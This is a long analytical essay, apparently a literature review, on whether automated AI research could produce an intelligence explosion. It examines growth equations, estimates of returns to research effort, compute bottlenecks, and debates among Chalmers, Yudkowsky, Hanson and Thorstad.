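It is harder to judge whether these results contain new ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He was stunned to find it in two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions, which were to very different problems. The model's October paper on the Riemann zeta function is similar. Leech and colleagues point out that it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

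In a log of discoveries, Sauer's trick would count as a new use of a familiar kind of idea, so these results are weaker evidence that AI can invent wholly new kinds. But people also make most of their discoveries by combining old ideas. Kruel's argument depends on AI having trouble discovering things that people haven't, and AI plainly doesn't have that trouble in mathematics.

Credit for a discovery is also sometimes unclear. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a benchmark of open problems, declined to count one as solved by AI because the human authors said they could not separate their own reasoning from the model's.

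The current pace may not last. Tao wrote in September that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison 2026). At 32 solved every six months, the remaining 68 problems on djbinder's list would run out in about thirteen months, and they are probably harder on average than those already solved. Mathematicians can pose new problems, but it takes time to learn which ones are worth solving.

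### Why the result may not carry over to AI research

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. A proof that passes a program such as Lean, which verifies every logical step, is correct, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the few that work. Improvements to AI training offer no such certainty. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A-Train*, explain that a new training method can differ from the old one at the very first step and still reach the goal sooner. It can also match the old one for many steps and then fall short. Confirming an improvement may therefore take a full training run. The search is worthwhile only if

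(time saved per run × number of later runs) > time spent on testing

This condition is easy to meet for a small model that trains in minutes. A company can't repeat a three-month training run for every idea, so it has to test ideas at a smaller scale and hope they still work at full size.

The differences between fields in 2026 roughly fit this explanation. METR found that reports of software vulnerabilities, which people can often confirm by running an attack, had risen sharply. For example, the data-transfer program cURL had 36 by late June, compared with 9 in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably accelerated, but seven measures of progress in optimisation showed no clear change. These included two public competitions to train small neural networks as quickly as possible. In one of them, AI had made five contributions, which together made up a fairly small share of the total progress.

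I would not put much weight on that null result, though.

The matrix exponent was one of the seven measures, and its record fell within two months. METR also warned that AI companies may be keeping their best findings secret. The seven measures therefore show that AI had not visibly transformed public work on optimisation by August, but they don't show that it can't.

A mathematical speed-up may also have no practical use. The exponent describes only how an algorithm's work grows with the size of the matrices. Lowering it from 3 to 2.25 would cut the work a thousandfold for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns if fixed overhead were ignored, but that overhead can outweigh the saving at any realistic size. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its overhead is enormous, and Maier concludes that practical computing would not change. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise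 knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, though he expected some of the ideas to become useful once people, or other AI models, had understood them.

### AI-found methods that have lowered costs

AI has already made some discoveries that make training or running AI more efficient. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests variations of programs, sped up an important matrix operation in the company's Gemini models by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent, which implies that the operation had accounted for about a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources (Google DeepMind, 2025). The gains can be larger where engineers have done less tuning. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the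 system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

Other systems have found similar savings. *AVO* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote code for attention, a central operation in language models. Its code ran up to 7 percent faster than cuDNN, a standard library of such routines, and up to 9.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, another leading implementation. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had redesigned the small draft model that guesses its upcoming text. Sol checks several guesses at once, which saves time when they are right. It ran hundreds of experiments on the design, and the changes made text generation over 15 percent more efficient.

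These savings are real but modest. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a 1 percent saving in training compute equals about three days of ordinary progress. An intelligence explosion would require many such savings in quick succession, or much larger ones.

Chen and colleagues report larger gains. They gave a coding agent 20 hours to speed up the fine-tuning, or further training, of small models that already worked. On new data, the resulting programs were 3.77 to 14.1 times as fast as tuned versions of a standard training program. The largest gain fell to 3.51 times against torchtitan, a stronger competitor. A 3.51-fold speedup would still be worth about fourteen months of progress if it carried over to the largest training runs, but it probably wouldn't, because the language models had fewer than two billion parameters and leading companies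 have already removed much of the waste that the agent found.

The agent also invented new methods, including a way of sorting values that keeps training stable when the computer stores each in only four bits. But most of the gain came from familiar techniques. In the search that led to the 14.1-fold gain, the agent first became 5.19 times as fast on its test task by packing the data more tightly and merging operations. Later additions, including a new method for eight-bit arithmetic, raised this to 6.97 times, a further improvement of about a third.

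## When the returns to intelligence exceed the cost of further research

A company that makes its models more efficient can run more automated researchers on the same hardware, and they can look for further efficiency gains. But each gain is usually harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025) explain in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers the hardware can run, progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

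### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. E is research labour, measured as the number of equally skilled researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress extra labour brings. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed staff can improve A by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, the percentage halves each time A doubles.

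Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. While people do the research, this rate falls unless companies keep hiring. If they hire just fast enough to keep it steady, A grows λ/β times as fast as the staff. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, and it is roughly the number of times A doubles when cumulative research doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r before AI automates anything. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the conventional model, returns are high enough for an explosion if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

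Under full automation, E depends on A. If a company's compute is fixed and each automated researcher needs half as much of it, the company can run twice as many. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. It crosses 1 at the same point but is otherwise a different number.)

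This is the searchlight model again, where each discovery now doubles A. Each doubling multiplies the AI's search speed by q = 2^λ and the difficulty by s = 2^β.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings A has risen 512-fold and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The time this takes is

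4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the model, infinitely many more doublings would occur in the following seven weeks, so the model must break down by the end of that period.

The 17-month figure is proportional to the length of the first doubling. If algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it doubles every 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up takes about 29 months. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month, because the automated workforce would be much larger than the human one. With the same λ and β, a further tenfold speed-up would take less than four months.

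The λ estimate of 1.40 is strange, though, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. If λ is really 1 and the estimate of r is right, β must be about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. If β instead stays at 1.01, there is no acceleration. Lowering β as well is the more reasonable correction, because historical growth rates give a more reliable estimate of the ratio of the two exponents than of either one alone. Still, an error in r matters far more than an error in the starting pace.

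With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take more than six years, and by the end A is growing at less than a third of its original percentage rate. But A keeps growing, eventually in proportion to the fifth power of time.

### Fast progress with r below 1

A value of r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, but software could still improve dramatically within a year. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. When Eth and Davidson wrote, the best AI systems were improving by roughly that much each year from software and hardware combined.

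In a more extreme case, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The first year would then bring about five years of progress at the 2025 pace, the second year about one and a half, and the third about one. Many people would call that first year an intelligence explosion, even though progress would slow throughout it. The initial speed would come from the sudden arrival of many automated researchers.

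Conversely, acceleration can be self-sustaining but very slow. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.98, so that r is slightly above 1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress takes more than 24 years to become ten times as fast. By then A would have to be 10⁵⁰ times its starting value, which is surely impossible on fixed hardware.

Progress becomes ten times as fast only after A has risen by a factor of 10^(1/(λ−β)), which is about 370 in the worked example. If better software could improve a system only a hundredfold on the same hardware, progress would never exceed about six times its starting pace, and would probably peak lower because it would slow near the limit.

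Progress on a fixed set of chips must have some limit, because the chips can run only a finite number of different programs and signals take time to cross them. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress could come first. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are presumably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible.

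Steady exponential growth would require r to be exactly 1, which seems very unlikely. But Eth and Davidson suggest that human reactions could keep growth close to exponential. People might restrict AI research when progress seemed too fast and relax the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as lockdowns and reopenings kept COVID infections from exploding or disappearing in many countries.

The equation is also an assumption. Ord points out that if dA/dt were proportional to A × log(A), growth would be faster than exponential, but A would never reach infinity in finite time. Each tenfold rise in A would add a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, so at high values of A growth would accelerate more gently than in the worked example.

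### Whether more copies amount to more research

The step from A to E assumes that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe. If research depends on a few exceptional minds, using efficiency gains to run more mediocre ones won't help much.

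The same objection implies that improvements in ability are more valuable than the model assumes. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so a more capable AI could add more research labour than the model counts. Ord calls the standard result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound. An AI could work on becoming smarter instead of cheaper to run, and would presumably do whichever helped more.

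In the comments on *Rebooting the singularity*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that introduces a paper by the poster and Tom Davidson, one reader objected that running two identical AI systems is not like hiring two people with different ideas and training. The poster replied that a lab that has already hired the best candidates must settle for weaker ones, while copies of a top researcher could retrain and come up with new ideas. The commenter accepted that a few copies would help but expected diminishing returns after that, because copies of one researcher would all have the same blind spots. The commenter added that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement more often than through a lone genius.

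With the worked example's values of λ and β, progress still accelerates if doubling A raises effective research labour by at least 65 percent, instead of the full 100. λ covers duplicated work, so it may already include part of any loss from copying. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to duplicate less work than people do, because AI systems can share databases and copy themselves after agreeing on a plan.

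### What Chalmers, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Thorstad disagree about

Chalmers's proportionality thesis describes the borderline case, in which r is 1. If every generation is smarter than the last by the same percentage and takes equally long to build the next, intelligence grows exponentially. That may still be enough for an explosion as Chalmers defined it in a 2012 reply to his critics, a rapid increase to far above human intelligence, because a high enough constant growth rate would achieve that. In his example where the thesis fails, the gains are 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and intelligence has a ceiling. This is more pessimistic than r being below 1, since A in the equation eventually passes every level for any constant r above zero.

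Yudkowsky framed the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much thinking power an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. In the "intelligence fizzle", one of the three cases he described, even exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. This is like having λ close to zero.

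The second case, "intelligence combustion", is roughly the view of the economist Robin Hanson, though Yudkowsky noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades because billions of people share and reinvest discoveries, and there is no reason to expect a switch from brains to silicon to change that. No single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. Growth would speed up gradually as AI labour became cheaper.

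But gradual change can still lead to very rapid growth. Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year, so he mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether one AI or one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's position on that looks weaker now, because Eth and Davidson guess that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide work on AI software, while Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But several companies might reach that point at about the same time, in which case none would necessarily dominate.

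Yudkowsky's third case is the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI can quickly turn its gains into better algorithms or more computing power. He compared the possibilities to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to. This k differs from r, since a pile with any constant k above 1 grows exponentially, which corresponds to an r of 1. How fast the pile grows also depends on how long the neutrons take to appear. The first pile, in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

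Thorstad thinks that such growth is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not met the burden of proof. He criticizes, among others, a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom argued that AI's resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance, may fall as AI gets better. A forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports that Bostrom inferred this from past improvements that doubled capability every 18 months. The inference amounts to setting β at zero and works only if research effort had stayed constant, but research effort had grown enormously.

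Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but r can be above 1 even when β is well above zero, as his own example of Moore's law shows. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over 43 years, so steady progress took about 18 times the research effort, or slightly more than four doublings. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times over the same period, which gives an r of about 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on better chips, progress would have accelerated sharply. Diminishing returns are only one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt, but they can't support much scepticism unless the growth in research effort is compared with the growth in capacity it produced.

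According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he also objected that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. This conflation amounts to assuming that E rises in proportion to A, an assumption that deserves scrutiny. The summary also reports his complaint that many of Bostrom's examples merely describe how AI might improve rapidly. The equation partly answers that complaint because it makes the outcome depend on quantities that researchers can try to measure.

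*Rebooting the singularity* answers differently, by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety but much easier to defend. Thorstad's arguments are strongest against growth that continues until machines are as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice, and less effective against a shorter burst.

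Both sides can cite the history of world population. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that population doubled five times between the start of the common era and 2000, from about 200 million to 6.4 billion, and that the doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people had more ideas about how to grow food, which supported still more people. Thorstad points to a 1960 model that extended this curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The model failed badly, but growth had in fact accelerated over a 32-fold increase in population. In the worked example, a 32-fold increase in A would make progress nearly four times as fast.

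### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

So far compute has been held fixed, but AI could also help people make more and better chips. Including these routes means combining feedback loops, which Cunningham and colleagues do using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one very low elasticity is enough to make the whole loop weak. Suppose improving algorithms by one percent makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and making AI one percent more capable speeds up algorithmic research by 0.5 percent. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

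Better algorithms also affect later research directly, mainly by leaving fewer easy ideas to find. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of all the loops, and progress accelerates if the total is greater than 1. In the standard model, the direct effect has a strength of 1−β and the loop through automated researchers has a strength of λ, so the condition is (1−β) + λ > 1, which is again λ > β. The group roughly calculates from company data that the loops are still too weak today for progress to accelerate.

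With several technologies, the values of r add up. Suppose software and chip technology each have an r of 0.6, and automated research labour grows by 10 percent. Software and chips then each improve by about 6 percent. The number of automated researchers depends on the product of the two, so it can grow by about 12 percent. This is more than the initial 10 percent, so progress accelerates, whereas it would slow down if only one of the technologies were improving.

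Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three such loops. They think r is around 1 for software and well above 1 for chip technology. For chip technology, they start with an estimate of about 5 for all spending on hardware research and cut it to about 3 to count only human thinking. They then double it because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and somewhat further because current chips may be nearing physical limits. The third loop is chip production, which would require robots to build factories. Doubling the number of robots could double the number they build, and any improvement in robot technology would push r above 1.

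They put the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The estimate rises to 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three. These are rough judgements that assume nobody deliberately slows the process. They are also correlated, because all three loops will be weak if extra intelligence turns out to be little help in research.

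Research can also accelerate because higher economic output pays for more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this effect in an economy where discoveries in one field also make research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

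Automating the wider economy could matter even more than automating research. In a review of this literature, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

These extra loops make some kind of acceleration much more likely than software alone would. They add less to the chance of years of progress in a few months, because chip factories take so long to build.

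## Measured returns to AI research

Researchers estimate r from historical data on a field's research effort and on how much its technology improved, looking for the value of r that best links the two. If both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose a field's staff doubles every two years while its products double in efficiency every year. Efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of staff, so r is 2.

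Economists developed this method for older technologies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that steady progress in fields such as farming, medicine and computer chips had required ever more research. They put r at about 0.32 for the whole US economy, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which means that doubling research effort raised productivity by only about 25 percent. Epoch AI repeated the analysis and got 0.25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015. With an r of 0.32, that growth rate produces productivity growth of about 1.4 percent a year.

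If AI research resembled the economy as a whole, software progress would slow down after full automation. But r varies widely between fields, and the record of Moore's law implies a value of about 5. Bloom and his colleagues also measured research effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if only labour grows, which is the relevant case for software that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

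The hardest part of measuring returns to research is often matching the research to the result, and this is a problem for AI too. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes economists who had to abandon a study of the falling price of light. Better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and the economists did not know how to build a data series that captured all the research behind them.

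### Chess engines and other software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Its developers estimate how many rating points each update adds. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Their central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This means that doubling the testing made the program about 1.8 times as efficient, slightly less than the doubling that self-sustaining acceleration would require.

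The estimate is close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. Progress was also uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. A simple ratio of growth rates would therefore depend heavily on the years chosen. The group fitted a statistical model that allows for such jumps.

They had much less data on four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and two kinds of general problem-solving software. For each, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI, where the three researchers worked, put more weight on the chess result and concluded that the data were consistent with explosive growth from software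 alone but not strong evidence for it.

A more basic reason for caution is that, according to Erdil and colleagues, measures of research effort often predict progress no better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. Research surely matters, so probably either the data are too noisy or the measures of effort are wrong.

### Estimates for AI

Eth and Davidson divided the pace of improvement in several areas of AI by the growth in research effort and got a range of 1 to 4. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated this ratio separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used published rates of efficiency improvement and measured research effort by the number of papers in each field, taken mostly from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Their central estimates range from about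 1.2 to 1.9.

The estimates are very uncertain, and only the 90 percent interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Doubling research makes algorithms only 1.3 times as efficient at the bottom of the interval for reinforcement learning, but nine times as efficient at the top of the interval for language models. The efficiency figures are also imprecise. In computer vision, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved about every 9 months, but the 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 25 months. Because each field has only a single average rate, the estimates depend partly on Ho and Whitfill's starting assumptions, which were deliberately vague and made exponential growth the typical outcome.

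They then measured effort differently, using OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. The growth rates imply that staff doubled about 1.23 times a year and compute about 1.88 times. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it accounted for roughly that share of research spending, and a company that spends sensibly should divide its spending in proportion to how much each input contributes. The weighted average is 1.66 doublings a year. Language models' training efficiency roughly tripled each year, which is 1.59 doublings. Dividing 1.59 by 1.66 gives an r of about 0.96.

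The newest estimate, from October 2026, is also close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on the compute needed to run an AI system, because this determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Its estimate of efficiency growth gives half the weight to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, and the other half to three measures of training efficiency. Together these imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

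The estimates behind this average vary widely. The price data alone would give an r of about 1.4. The lowest of the four measures, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, would give about 0.1.

| Estimate | Field or data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
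| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.727–2.094 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.380–2.708 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.069–3.212 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI staff and compute | about 0.96 | none given |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running costs and training efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

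The October paper also estimates a second kind of return, which is how quickly better AI removes the bottleneck of tasks that only people can do. In its model, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1. The paper estimates the second at 3.45 (95 percent interval: 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency looks like the more likely obstacle. But that estimate depends on how much of research work consists of very long tasks, which the paper infers from just 15 software and research tasks that took people more than four hours. Using every task longer than one hour would lower the estimate to about 1.4.

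### Errors that raise or lower the estimates

Compute grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover, and more compute lets researchers run more experiments. Attributing all the resulting progress to researchers therefore makes an estimate too high. With the OpenAI figures, dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of about 1.3, and including compute lowers it to 0.96.

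The effective value could be lower still if automated researchers multiplied while compute stayed fixed. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard assumption under which labour can partly make up for missing compute. Since only labour grows, and it makes up a third of research effort, they divide every estimate by three. The OpenAI figure falls to about 0.3 and even the language model figure to about 0.6. This correction alone would rule out self-sustaining acceleration from software, but it assumes that experiments will remain as important as their share of spending suggests.

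Other errors make r too low. Most estimates count only improvements in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They leave out gains from later training, which teaches a model to reason or follow instructions, and from better tools for using the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that efficiency grows threefold a year for pretraining, but 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole process. With OpenAI's growth in staff and compute, the 3.5-fold figure would raise r from 0.96 to about 1.1, and the tenfold figure would raise it to about 2.0. The broader figures arguably fit better because the staff and compute in the calculation went into every stage. But few companies have disclosed how much compute they used to train models since 2024, so the tenfold figure is hard to check.

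The way labour is measured could raise or lower the estimate of r. A count of papers on language models misses useful work in other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, relies on shortcuts between layers called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. But adding every computer vision paper to the count would mostly add work that has nothing to do with language models.

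Counting only company staff leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r, by an amount that depends on which researchers are counted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year. Using that figure instead of growth at the leading companies would raise the paper's estimate of r from 1.07 to more than 4. That estimate is surely too high if most outside researchers contribute little to the best models, and Ho and Whitfill note that academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest training runs.

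Using headcounts also assumes that every researcher is equally productive. If companies hired the best people first, effective labour grew more slowly than staff numbers and the true r is higher. Estimates usually assume that efficiency improved at a constant rate, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have sped up progress.

Several of these corrections are larger than the distance between the central estimates and 1, so we shouldn't treat 0.96 as evidence that progress will slow or 1.26 as evidence that it will accelerate. The estimates do count against the view that AI research has returns as low as those of the whole economy, unless the correction for fixed compute is right.

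Better figures may already exist inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems for research, although spending on this compute would replace much of the payroll after full automation. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would separate the effects of compute and labour, but only a few companies could afford to test the results on the largest models.

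### The choice of scale

Even with perfect records, it would be unclear how to measure progress. Computer chess has improved linearly in rating points but exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord warns that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem, and that there is little agreement on which scale is more natural.

The choice of performance measure can move r across the threshold of 1. Suppose that each doubling of research adds 200 points to the rating of a chess program that starts at 3,000. The first doubling raises the rating by about 7 percent, which gives an r of about 0.09. But the same 200 points multiply the program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 3.2, which gives an r of about 1.7.

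Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponential growth in research eventually produces exponential growth in output. This rules out ratings that rise in a straight line but leaves many other scales. For example, if a quantity grows exponentially, so does its square, and r is twice as large when measured with the square.

The threshold of 1 has a clear meaning only if doubling A also doubles the amount of research that AI can do. Running costs come closest to meeting this condition, but most estimates for AI use other measures. The computer vision figure is based on how efficiently a system trains, and the reinforcement learning figure on how few examples it needs. If doubling one of these measures increased the research AI could do by only 41 percent, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by multiplying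 the effects around the whole loop. Changing the scale for capability makes one link look stronger and another weaker without changing the product.

Measuring intelligence itself would be even harder, because nobody knows whether an AI that is twice as intelligent is worth two researchers or two thousand. Ho and Whitfill point out that accounting for intelligence could raise r, because greater intelligence may be extremely valuable in research, or lower it, because intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

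The choice of scale can also affect whether growth counts as explosive. Ord shows that a measure can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not, although if a measure reaches infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm. Chan and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it compares dates. An AI system that appears in 2029 instead of 2035 is six years early on every scale. But to predict such a change from r, researchers still need to know how much more research a better system can do.

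## Whether computing power, data or training time would stop the loop

An r above 1 leads to acceleration only if nothing else holds the researchers back. Automated researchers would also need chips to run experiments, data to train new systems, and time for both. If any of these stayed fixed while the number of researchers multiplied, progress could stall long before good ideas ran out.

### Too few chips for experiments

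Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a month. If each result requires one researcher and one experiment, a thousand researchers produce ten results a month, the same as ten researchers. Economists call such inputs complements. If researchers can instead work out by reasoning what an experiment would show, the inputs are substitutes, and the laboratory benefits from every researcher it adds.

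Most research is somewhere in between, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes where. A standard formula combines experimental compute K and labour L into total research effort F:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (At exactly 1, F is the square root of K × L.) If K, L and F all start at 1 and only labour grows, the results are:

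| σ | F with 100 times the labour | F with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find. But with a σ of 0.8, research effort could rise as much as 16-fold before reaching that cap, which might be enough to compress years of progress into months for a while.

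Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. A company trying to minimize its costs buys relatively more of whatever becomes relatively cheaper. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, the company should raise its compute per employee by a factor of 2^σ, so Whitfill and Wu could estimate σ from the size of the response. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database and compute prices from chip rental rates. For pay, they used financial statements where available and otherwise job advertisements and salary websites.

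Their baseline calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and got a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

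The two calculations give different results because compute became cheaper while full-sized experiments became more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that wages double, the price of compute falls by 90%, and the largest training run becomes 100 times as big. Compute is then 20 times cheaper relative to wages, but a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to wages. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If research depends on the total amount of compute, they switched to the cheaper input, as one would expect if compute and staff are substitutes. If it depends on the number of full-sized experiments, they spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

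In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual threshold of r = 1 applies. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold rises to 3 when labour makes up a third of research spending, which has the same effect as Ho and Whitfill's division of r by three. If σ is below 1, unlimited acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

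Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was constant but not a third, σ would be unaffected, but if the fraction changed over the years, σ could be wrong. They warn that the error could be especially bad in the estimate that counts experiments, because a constant fraction means that every company could always run the same number of full-sized ones. However, if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, and it changed σ greatly.

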